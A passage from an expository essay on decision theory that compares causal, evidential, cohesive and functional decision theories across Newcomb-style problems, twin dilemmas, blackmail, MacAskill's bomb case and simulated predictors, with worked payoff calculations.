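| A follower of CDT who can't bind herself | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| A follower of CDT who binds herself for free before the prediction | One box | $990,000 |
| A follower of CDT who pays $500,000 to do so | One box | $490,000 |
| A follower of EDT who can't bind herself | One box | $990,000 |

The first three women follow the same theory and differ only in the device and its price. People can easily credit a theory with a win that came from the power to bind oneself. A causalist makes this mistake if she says that CDT makes people rich in Newcomb's problem, because a sensible causalist would have bound herself beforehand. So does anyone who gives the followers of a favourite theory perfect control over their future acts and then compares them with causalists who have none. A fair comparison gives the power to both sides or to neither. In this problem, followers of CDT and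 EDT do equally well if both can bind themselves before the prediction, and followers of EDT end up $979,000 ahead if nobody can.

Even so, a follower of CDT who can bind herself to one-boxing doesn't always have a reason to. She has none if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. Meacham notes that a follower of EDT would still bind herself in the transparent problem if she could act before seeing the boxes, because doing so would be good evidence of a full box.

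### Is the lack of it an excuse?

Meacham agrees that binding is useful but denies that it excuses a decision theory's bad results. He attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, Eve's expulsion doesn't count against CDT. The losses of EDT's followers in the transparent problem and the Yankees example don't count against EDT either, since the followers could avoid both by binding themselves in advance.

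His objection is that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, because she has more acts to choose from. Eve would have been fine if she had been able to bind herself, but we wanted to know what she should do in the situation where she can't. Knowing everything would also have helped her, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who don't know everything.

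It would be a good excuse if no theory could do better without binding. Meacham therefore constructs one that can. Call a complete set of instructions, which says what to do in every decision problem you might meet, a *comprehensive strategy*. His *cohesive decision theory* recommends whatever act belongs to the best such strategy, and it assesses the strategies by the beliefs and desires you started with:

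Cohesive value of strategy S = the sum, over all ways w that the world might be, of c(w : S) × u(w)

Here u gives your initial utilities and c your initial probabilities. The colon is a placeholder, which an evidentialist reads as "given that you follow S" and a causalist reads in terms of what following S would bring about. In effect, you do now what you would have bound yourself to do at the beginning, without needing a device, willpower or advance warning. Eve may stop after a hundred pieces, and the traveller pays when he gets home.

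Critics object that a person should act on her current beliefs rather than her initial ones. Meacham answers that she does use what she has learned, because a strategy can make her acts depend on what she comes to believe. Her initial beliefs serve only to rank the strategies. If critics insist that it is unreasonable to follow a strategy that looks worse by her current beliefs, he thinks they are assuming the standard theory. He is right, but he has no neutral argument for his own theory either. He defends it by its results, and admits that some are hard to accept. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his theory she should go, even though she will probably drink.

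Greene finds a further difficulty in the causal version. One-boxing is the better strategy if the prediction has yet to be made, and two-boxing is better if it has already been made. But Meacham suggests that the initial beliefs might be those of someone with no evidence at all, and such a person would hardly know the date. The calculation is the same as for the device of uncertain timing, so at 99% accuracy the theory recommends one box only if the initial probability that the prediction is still to come exceeds about 1 in 980, and it is hard to say what that probability would be.

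Choosing between plans can also leave you worse off than choosing between acts. In his blog posts on decision theory, Schwarz describes a case he calls Middle Knowledge. You can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a black box and a white box, where you may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever of those two boxes she thinks you would take. Suppose she is reliable, you are sure you will go left, and you have no idea which box you would take on the right. If you are a causalist ranking complete plans, you value "right, then black" and "right, then white" at $5 each, because the money is equally likely to be in either box. The plan to go left is therefore best. But if you consider only the first step, going right is worth about $10, because whichever box you then took would almost certainly be the one with the money.

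### Each choice on its own

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects assessing plans at all. In "Options and Diachronic Tragedy" (2015), he holds that an agent's options at a time are the decisions she can make at that time. If no decision Eve can make now would lead her to take exactly a hundred pieces, she doesn't have that option, and we can't criticise her for failing to choose it. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly argue that a special rule for whole sequences of choices could never motivate anyone, because people face their decisions one at a time.

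This is uncomfortable, because Eve can see from the start where her choices will lead and makes them anyway. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne try to make it easier to accept by replacing her with infinitely many advisers, each of whom decides about one piece. Each adviser wants only what is best for Eve and can't influence the others, so he is right to recommend taking his piece. But Eve is one person who can remember what she planned, and McClennen would say that this lets her do better than a group of separate advisers. Hedden denies that being one person makes a difference to what is rational, because he thinks rationality depends only on the agent's state of mind at the time, and her past plans have no special authority over her.

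The toxin puzzle causes him a different problem. If options are decisions, then deciding tonight to drink the toxin looks like an option worth a million dollars, and he should recommend it. He can reply that a person who expects to back out isn't able to make that decision, which is Parfit's point about the traveller. Her options tonight then depend on what she believes about tomorrow. Schwarz has argued that we shouldn't identify options with intentions or acts of will.

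### Whether the decision already exists

That leaves the standard Newcomb problem, in which you have no warning. Wolfgang Spohn, a causalist, argues in "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion: Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box" (2011) that CDT recommends taking one box even there. Schwarz reports that Spohn thinks we should all become one-boxers before we have any idea that we will meet a predictor.

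Schwarz objects that we don't know which predictor we will meet. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what you would do in Newcomb's original problem and has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, since the opaque box's contents depend only on what you would do in the original. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000, and committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Without knowing which game is more likely, we can't say which commitment is worth more. One of his readers answers that people often benefit from being trustworthy and rarely from being untrustworthy. Schwarz agrees that such cases might be common if people cared only about things like money, but says they also care about other people and about doing the right thing.

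An ordinary causal model begins with the act. In his main argument, Spohn adds the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce it. This state of mind already exists when the predictor examines the agent, and it causes both what he puts in the box and what she later takes. So if we count her decision as part of that state, deciding to take one box helps cause the predictor to put the million there. The same reasoning leads Spohn to drink the toxin.

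The obvious reply is that even if she was a one-boxer on Friday, when the predictor examined her, she can still reconsider on Monday when she faces the boxes. If she can change her mind, taking both boxes will get her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever happened on Friday. If she can't, she is like someone who bought the device. Schwarz says that a person who has bound herself no longer decides anything and merely carries out the plan, so in that case her million should be credited to binding herself.

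Spohn could say that a person who would reconsider on Monday was already disposed to do so on Friday, and that the predictor would have noticed. This is true, and it explains why people who reconsider usually find the box empty. A causalist will still say that the person's thinking on Monday comes too late to affect what the predictor noticed. To reject this objection, one would have to hold that the reasoning the predictor examined on Friday and the reasoning the person goes through on Monday are a single decision, which the person makes on both occasions.

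## When the same decision is made in more than one place

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. More than one thing can compute the same function, just as two calculators can work out the same sum. If a calculator in Paris shows 7336 as the answer to 6288 + 1048, a working calculator in Tokyo will show 7336 too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two calculators *subjunctively depend* on the function they both compute.

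A predictor with an accurate model of your reasoning is like the calculator in Tokyo. When you imagine taking both boxes, you should imagine your function giving that answer wherever it is computed, including in the predictor's model, and therefore that the opaque box is probably empty. Not every correlation works this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Similarly, the condition that causes both smoking and cancer in the Smoking Lesion doesn't compute Susan's decision, so FDT recommends that she smoke, even though it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

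Written side by side, the formulas for CDT and FDT look very similar:

CDT's choice = the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT's choice = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the agent's expected utility under a supposition, and x is what she has observed. P gives her probabilities, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. "Do" marks an intervention, which changes only what depends on the variable it sets. In CDT the variable is the physical act, so only the act's effects change. In FDT the variable is the output of her decision function, and G has an arrow from that output to every place where something computes it.

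The formulas also differ in how they use the agent's observation x. CDT holds x fixed. FDT uses x only to pick out which of her function's outputs to vary, the output given x. It doesn't hold fixed that the agent sees x, since she might not have seen it if her function had a different output. This is why an agent who follows FDT takes one box even when she can see the million.

### The dilemma against an exact copy

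Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. You and your twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. You must each cooperate or defect, and you each care only about how much money you get. You both know that you reason the same way from the same considerations.

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $1,000,000 | You get $0 |
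| You defect | You get $1,001,000 | You get $1,000 |

A follower of CDT treats her twin's choice as something she can't affect. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

A follower of FDT reasons like this:

1. One function is producing both choices, mine and my twin's.
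2. If it outputs "cooperate", we both cooperate and I get $1,000,000.
3. If it outputs "defect", we both defect and I get $1,000.
4. The million is better, so the output is "cooperate".

The twin does the same, and each gets the million. Neither has to care about the other, make a binding commitment, or hear about the dilemma in advance.

The similarity needn't be certain. Suppose the other person computes your function with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with a probability c that doesn't depend on your choice. Under FDT, cooperating is worth 1,000,000s + 1,000,000c(1 − s), and defecting is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000c(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore better whenever s is above one in a thousand.

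A causalist who defects against her twin can repeat Lewis's excuse that she never had a chance at the million, because her twin was going to defect. A follower of FDT will answer that the twin was going to defect only because their shared reasoning led to defection, and that it could have led to cooperation. The FDT follower compares only the outcomes where both cooperate or both defect, because the same calculation can't give two answers. She therefore sees the million as one of the outcomes she can choose, while the causalist thinks it depends on her twin's choice, which she can't affect.

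EDT also recommends cooperating, since your cooperation is excellent evidence of your twin's. Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to distinguish EDT from FDT. You have heard a rumour that your house has a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask you for $1,000. She sends the letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on anyone's decision function. If the chance of termites is t, people who refuse lose $1,000,000t on average, and people who pay lose a further $1,000(1 − t).

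### If the function had given another answer

Logic determines what a function outputs. If your function returns "cooperate" in the dilemma with the twin, it is as impossible for it to return "defect" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. But to compare the options, you have to suppose each output in turn, and at least one of these suppositions is impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*, and they have no satisfactory account of which counterpossibles are true.

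The formula doesn't resolve this difficulty, because it takes the diagram G as given. Someone who already has a diagram of everything that would vary with her function's output can apply the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to construct such a diagram from observation and experiment, or whether it can be done satisfactorily. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

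Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, sets out three reasons for doubt in *On Functional Decision Theory*:

- **Too much may follow.** When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then had it recommended two-boxing the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have held a million, or a round square.
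- **The probabilities may not be coherent.** An agent who supposes the false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic entails that the function doesn't have that output, so she is certain of some facts and also certain of something they rule out.
- **It is unclear how far the change extends.** If we suppose that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, can we hold its answers to other problems fixed? If not, it may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

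Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. The comparison is fair for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function will output, but less apt for the agent they describe, who is almost certain she will take one box and still has to imagine her function outputting two. When mathematicians suppose something they believe to be false, they are usually looking for a contradiction.

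They also argue that causalists are no better off. Only one act is possible in a deterministic world, they say, so a follower of CDT who compares two acts must also imagine something impossible. Schwarz replies that a causalist who asks what would happen if you took one box can also imagine your reasoning ending in that choice, and that it is mathematically possible for someone to reason that way. He suggests that FDT should start from a similar supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is false of some agents but not impossible. That would remove the impossibility, but a theory would still need an account of what else varies with the kind of agent you are.

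In "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory" (2019), William MacAskill asks whether there is always a fact about which function something computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes a different function from ours if its users read the sign as we do, but the same function in a different notation if they use the sign for positive numbers. The calculator's inner workings are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which function it computes. This hardly matters for an exact copy of you, which shares your notation. But a predictor may represent your reasoning in very different terms from yours, and then it could be unclear whether he is computing your function.

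### A dollar for the blackmailer

Even if somebody solved these problems and could calculate what FDT recommends in every case, Schwarz thinks some of the recommendations would be insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz says of course you should pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that can be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

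Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to you of $1,000,000, unless you send her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she always targets people who would pay and mistakenly targets a share e of those who would refuse:

- People who would pay lose $1,000 every time.
- People who would refuse lose 1,000,000e on average.

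At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so a follower of FDT refuses, even after she has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100, and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) By the same calculation, if ruin costs you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing Schwarz's demand for $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. So FDT doesn't recommend refusing every small demand from a clever blackmailer, though Schwarz can stipulate one accurate enough that it does.

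He admits that calling the recommendation insane isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who are being blackmailed, followers of CDT lose a dollar and followers of FDT lose everything. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count the occasions when nobody blackmails them.

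Even that is doubtful in another of his cases. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. Followers of FDT in his position therefore have much worse lives than followers of CDT, who have no children and are content.

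One of Schwarz's readers replied that FDT still does better because it makes its followers more likely to exist. But among people who exist and face the choice, followers of CDT do better. FDT does better only if we count never having existed as a loss, and it isn't obvious who suffers that loss.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right-hand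 box and so put the bomb in the other. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or anyone's later predictions about you.

MacAskill thinks that you should obviously pay the $100. According to FDT, you should take the bomb. The calculation has the same form as in the blackmail case:

- People who would take the right-hand box pay $100 every time.
- People who would take the left-hand box, even after reading such a note, pay nothing, except that one in 10^24 of them burns to death.

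Taking the left-hand box therefore has the better average unless you value your life at more than 10^26 dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is better to be the kind of agent who refuses blackmail. A defender of FDT can make the same argument here, and add that we should judge the policy before the situation arises rather than from inside the one case where it goes wrong. The policy is excellent when judged in advance. People accept far greater risks than one in 10^24 whenever they cross a road, often for much less than $100. CDT would recommend this policy too if you could choose it before the prediction.

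But given what she can see, someone who has read the note faces certain death if she takes the left-hand box, not a risk of one in 10^24. The policy was supposed to keep the bomb away, and it has failed, as the policy of Parfit's islander did. She may also never have had a chance to adopt the policy while it could still affect the predictor, who died long ago. So "before the situation arises" refers to a point of view that she must adopt now to follow FDT, not to a moment when she had a choice. The policy's average loss is small, but that can't show that she ought to adopt this point of view.

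A follower of FDT will reject this separation between the policy and the act. She thinks there is only one decision, her function's decision about what to do on reading such a note, and that the predictor's simulation made it too. So the dispute is again about what she should hold fixed. The bomb case is an objection specifically to her not holding fixed what she sees.

This part can be separated from the idea that one decision can occur in several places. An agent could consider different outputs of her function everywhere it is computed and still rule out whatever her observations exclude. She would cooperate with her twin and take one box when she can't see inside, because in those cases she doesn't yet know what the twin or the predictor did. She would also pay the blackmailer and avoid the bomb. She would lose in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver's prediction depends on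 what she would do once she can see that she is safe. So the bomb is a strong objection to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, but someone who accepts the objection can still agree with them about the twin.

### A predictor who looks at records

Most of this discussion assumes that the predictor models your reasoning. Neal thinks the debate has gone on so long partly because people rarely ask how the predictor makes its predictions. He describes a predictor who could exist today and doesn't model your reasoning. This predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born or whether they have taken a philosophy course, and predicts from statistics on how often people in each category take one box.

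Here is one of Neal's numerical examples. Four-fifths of the population belong to group A, in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to group B, in which 55% do. The predictor always expects people in group B to take one box. For people in group A he chooses at random, predicting one box 13.9% of the time. He is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. At that accuracy one-boxers average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. The averages within each group look quite different:

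| | Chance that the opaque box is full | One-boxers average | Two-boxers average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In both groups, two-boxers are $1,000 richer. One-boxers do better overall only because 73% of them belong to group B, compared with about 11% of two-boxers. If you knew your group, EDT too would recommend taking both boxes. So Neal requires that you not know your group, or at least that you know too little about the groups for that knowledge to help. His example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor may rely on church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and you don't know which.

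Neal argues that you should take both boxes here. You would want both if you knew how your choice and the prediction were linked, whatever the link, and not knowing is no reason to leave $1,000 behind. He supports this with an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction about everyone. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take only that box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you know that 80% of people would choose the same way, but not which way. If you consider yourself typical, your choice gives you a probability of 0.8 that most people choose as you do, so EDT recommends taking one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, who therefore can't argue that their choice makes people richer.

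An evidentialist can accept Neal's argument and still prefer to learn that she is about to take one box. But the argument weakens the appeal to one-boxers' greater wealth, because they are never the richer group in the impersonal problem, and in the town they are richer only because of who they are.

In the town, FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Bowling scores don't compute anyone's decision function, so if a follower of FDT imagines her function giving a different output, the prediction stays the same, as Susan's cancer does in the Smoking Lesion. If followers of FDT are divided between the groups as other two-boxers are, they will average $231,000 while one-boxers average $770,000. The argument from wealth then counts against FDT just as it does against CDT, and followers of FDT have to rely on Lewis's excuse.

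The predictor's statistics come from other people's choices, which complicates the case. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when a group of FDT followers are deciding whether to vote, each should recognise that the others will reason as she does. If enough people in the predictor's sample follow FDT, FDT's recommendation affects the statistics. One-boxing will then be better if it raises the chance of a full box by more than one in a thousand. Whether FDT recommends one-boxing may therefore depend on how many people follow it.

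MacAskill objects to the line that FDT draws between predictors and mere correlations. Suppose some physical trait makes people likely to take one box and also, with no predictor involved, causes money to appear in their box. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone checks people for the trait and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects followers of FDT to switch to one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that another agent's involvement should matter so much. They can avoid this arbitrariness by recommending both boxes in each case, since checking for a trait isn't computing a decision. But a predictor could go on to study your personality, then your arguments, then your whole brain. At some point the predictor would be computing your decision function, and FDT as it stands has no criterion for identifying that point.

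### A predictor who simulates you

Neal thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating your thoughts. On a functionalist view, where having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulated person would also be conscious and have experiences just like yours. So when you face the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one, and Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends taking one box.

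The sums are simple if the predictor runs one reliable simulation and you think it equally likely that you are either person. Compare one-boxing with two-boxing, holding the other person's choice fixed as CDT requires:

- If you are simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, and the real participant gets $1,000,000 more.
- If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. It remains better as long as your probability of being simulated is above 1 in 1,001. A simulated choice to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box, so the argument doesn't depend on evidence about the past or on impossible suppositions.

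The calculation requires the simulated person to care about the real one's money. If each of them wants only money she can spend herself, a simulated one-boxer gains nothing. Then only the possibility that you are real matters, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem specify that participants don't care what other participants receive, so the argument works only if the simulated person counts the real one's winnings as her own. It is natural for her to do so, since she has all your memories and takes herself to be you. But wanting to be rich is different from wanting the person who walked into this room to be rich. If she exists only until the simulation ends, the second desire can be satisfied without the first.

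FDT recommends taking one box even if you don't suspect that you are being simulated, and regardless of whether the simulation is conscious or whom it cares about. The two theories would therefore disagree about a predictor who accurately worked out your decision through a process that wasn't conscious, if such a predictor is possible.

A defender of FDT, quoted in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar argument against the blackmail case, that the person who receives the demand may be only a hypothetical version of you. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This is a good answer if the hypothetical version is merely imagined, but he couldn't be so sure if the predictor ran conscious simulations.

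The predictor in MacAskill's bomb case ran a simulation. Suppose the simulated person was conscious, read the same note and cared about the real person. CDT then recommends whichever box you are confident you would take. If you are confident that you would take the right-hand box, the note appears both in the simulation and in reality, so you may well be real. Taking the left-hand box would then mean about an even chance of burning to death to save $100, so CDT recommends the right-hand one. If you are confident that you would take the left-hand box, real people like you almost never see such a note, so you are almost certainly simulated. Choosing the right-hand box would then make the predictor plant a bomb for a real person who will take the left-hand box anyway, so CDT recommends the left-hand one.

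With several simulations, the best choice may be a random one. Neal finds that this can happen if each simulation is somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several to get a better prediction. A simplified case shows why. Suppose he runs eleven simulations and fills the box if at least six of the simulated people take one box. You and they all use the same chance of taking both boxes, but the simulations are too crude to reproduce how your own coin lands, so each person gets her own result. The real participant's average winnings are then:

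| Chance of taking both boxes | With one simulation | With eleven simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5% | $950,050 | $1,000,044 |
| 20% | $800,200 | $988,546 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With one simulation, each percentage point of two-boxing costs about $10,000 on average, through the chance of losing the million, and gains only $10. With eleven simulations, a 5% chance of two-boxing gains $50 on average and costs less than $6, because six or more of them almost never two-box.

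A follower of CDT who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the twelve people reaches the same result. If the others nearly always take one box, her choice will hardly ever tip the majority, so she should take both boxes to get the extra $1,000 in case she is real. If the others take both boxes too often, she is more likely to tip the majority and should take one box. The two choices are equally good for her when everyone takes both boxes about 5.4% of the time. This rate also gives the real participant the highest average payoff.

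Less reliable simulations can remove the advantage of sometimes taking both boxes. If each simulation also has a 10% chance of producing the opposite choice, some simulated people will take both boxes even when the real participant never would. With eleven simulations, this makes the majority less secure, and she does best to take one box every time. With thirty-one, the errors rarely add up to a majority, so she again does better by occasionally taking both boxes.

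## Which decision problems make a fair test

How much money a decision theory's followers make depends on which predictors they meet. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Followers of CDT and FDT can't get the money, whatever they choose. Another mind reader could reward the followers of a different theory instead, so no theory wins on every conceivable problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to FDT, and *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes the same point about decision theories in general.

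Paying people for their theory seems like an obvious cheat, but a predictor can get much the same effect by paying them for what they would do in a different problem. In Newcomb's Revenge, the case Schwarz invented, the demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, adds a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes only to people who would take one box in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in Apology, as in Revenge. If the predictors never make mistakes, the winnings are:

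| | People who one-box in the original | People who two-box in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Revenge favours two-boxers by exactly as much as Apology favours one-boxers, so a writer can make either disposition look profitable by mentioning only the game that favours it.

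### Payment for acts and payment for theories

Yudkowsky and Soares propose to count only fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves "in the dilemma at hand". Her reasoning may affect her winnings only through that behaviour. Newcomb's problem passes this test, but the mind reader's game fails it. Revenge and Apology also fail, because their payoffs depend on behaviour in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and that they haven't managed to construct one in which it loses to a rival.

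Yudkowsky and Soares also admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent called Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the game is plainly unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her score with the score a follower of CDT gets when the copy is of him instead, but they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another.

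It is also hard to say whether two situations are separate dilemmas or parts of the same one. Schwarz sees no reason to call Revenge less fair than the original, since both demons reward a disposition. The obvious reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards the disposition you are about to act on. But in the transparent Newcomb problem, someone who sees an empty box has lost the million because of what she would have done had she seen it full. If seeing a full box and seeing an empty one are different situations, this problem is unfair for the same reason as Revenge. Defenders of FDT count them as parts of one problem, and FDT's advantage in this case depends on counting them that way.

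The requirement of accurate beliefs also causes trouble. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that FDT loses in Revenge only if the demon predicts your choice by simulating you and deceiving the simulated person about which game she is in. If she knows that her choice might be used in Revenge, she takes both boxes, and the real player leaves with $1,001,000. One reader objected that she would then no longer be facing Newcomb's original problem. A defender of the post conceded that a version of Revenge with higher stakes can change what FDT does in the original problem. Suppose the original problem has stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Revenge that depends on it has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. An agent who thinks she might be in either will take both boxes even in the small game. FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent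 might be facing and how likely they are.

Causalists object instead that Newcomb's problem was unfair from the start. Another reader of the post proposed that a problem is unfair if it punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation, judged by its effects. Newcomb's problem is unfair on this definition because the predictor penalises people for choosing that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Yudkowsky's earlier reply that the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box. An agent may have no control over which decision procedure she has, but they think it is much harder to argue that she has no control over what she does. They add that "the problem rewards irrationality" can't be an argument against a theory that recommends one-boxing, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational.

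None of this answers Lewis's excuse that the million is out of a two-boxer's reach by the time she chooses. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, all she had to do was *predictably* take one box, but whether she would predictably do so was settled before she chose. So "fair" can mean that the payoffs don't depend on how people reason, or that everybody has the same outcomes open to them. Newcomb's problem is fair in the first sense but, on a causalist's account of what is open to people, unfair in the second. Fairness in the first sense also doesn't make a problem decisive. MacAskill's bomb case seems to be fair in that sense, and FDT does better on average there, but many people still think FDT gives terrible advice in that case.

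### The baseball bets

Arntzenius's example of the Yankees and the Red Sox was an early attempt to find a problem in which followers of EDT are the ones who end up poor. It is easier to see what goes wrong if we write down the value that EDT gives each bet before and after the predictor speaks:

| | Before the announcement | Told she will win her bet | Told she will lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $0.70 | $1 | −$2 |
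| Bet on the Red Sox | −$0.70 | $2 | −$1 |

A follower of EDT at first prefers the Yankees, but she knows she will prefer the Red Sox once she hears the announcement, whatever it is.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) considers foreseeable reversals like this a defect in themselves. He asks you to imagine a friend who started with the same beliefs as you, has the same desires, and has since learned something he may not tell you. If he advises you on what to do, surely you should take his advice. Your later self is in the friend's position when she has only learned more, so you should already value each act at the average of the values you expect her to give it. EDT violates this principle. Suppose one box holds $1, the other may hold $10, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent who follows EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. Yet once she sees what the boxes hold,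 she will value two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing, whether or not the $10 is there.

CDT satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem. New evidence can change only the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses K, and her expected future probabilities equal her current ones.

Ahmed and Price objected in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averaged the returns over the wrong population of acts. They argued that he should have compared only bettors who have heard the same announcement.

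The example is also less favourable to CDT than it looks. After the announcement, a causalist's beliefs about the game should depend on which bet she expects to make. If she is undecided, she still gives the Yankees a 90% chance, and CDT recommends betting on them. But if she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees and then hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Yankees will lose, and CDT recommends switching. People who always bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents on average, but a follower of CDT won't necessarily always bet on them.

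### A payoff that nobody consults

In Weatherson's game with the coin and the demon, the follower of EDT averages 42, while the other player averages 127 by following a version of CDT that Gallow, among others, has defended. When the coin lands tails, announcing Up is worth 34 if the demon expected Up and 40 if he expected Down. Announcing Down is worth 22 if he expected Up and 44 if he expected Down. Gallow's theory recommends Up because its two payoffs add up to 74, against 66 for Down. Arntzenius and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson have defended causal theories that agree with EDT in this case and recommend Down, because Down is worth 44 when the demon predicts it correctly and Up is worth only 34. Their followers would also average 42. Weatherson distinguishes four families of causal theory that give different advice in such cases, so it is misleading to say that CDT wins the game.

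Weatherson also shows how easily he could have made EDT win. The table of payoffs gives 400 to a player who announces Up on heads when the demon guesses tails. Call that number x. Since followers of Gallow's theory always announce Up and the demon can only guess at random, they average

(40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4 = (108 + x) / 4.

When x is 400, this is 127. When x is 60, it is 42, which ties with EDT, and when x is 50, it is 39.5, so EDT wins. But everyone announces Up on heads as long as x is positive, and x doesn't affect what anyone should do on tails, the only case where the two theories disagree. So the winner depends on x, even though neither theory uses x to decide what to do on tails.

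This is awkward for evidentialists who use arguments from wealth against CDT, but it is not a reason to prefer the theory that happens to win at 400.

### A message about a scandal

The termite letter comes from an earlier problem, now usually called XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised as an objection to EDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A share-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, asks it for $100 million on the same terms as the termite letter. She writes only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

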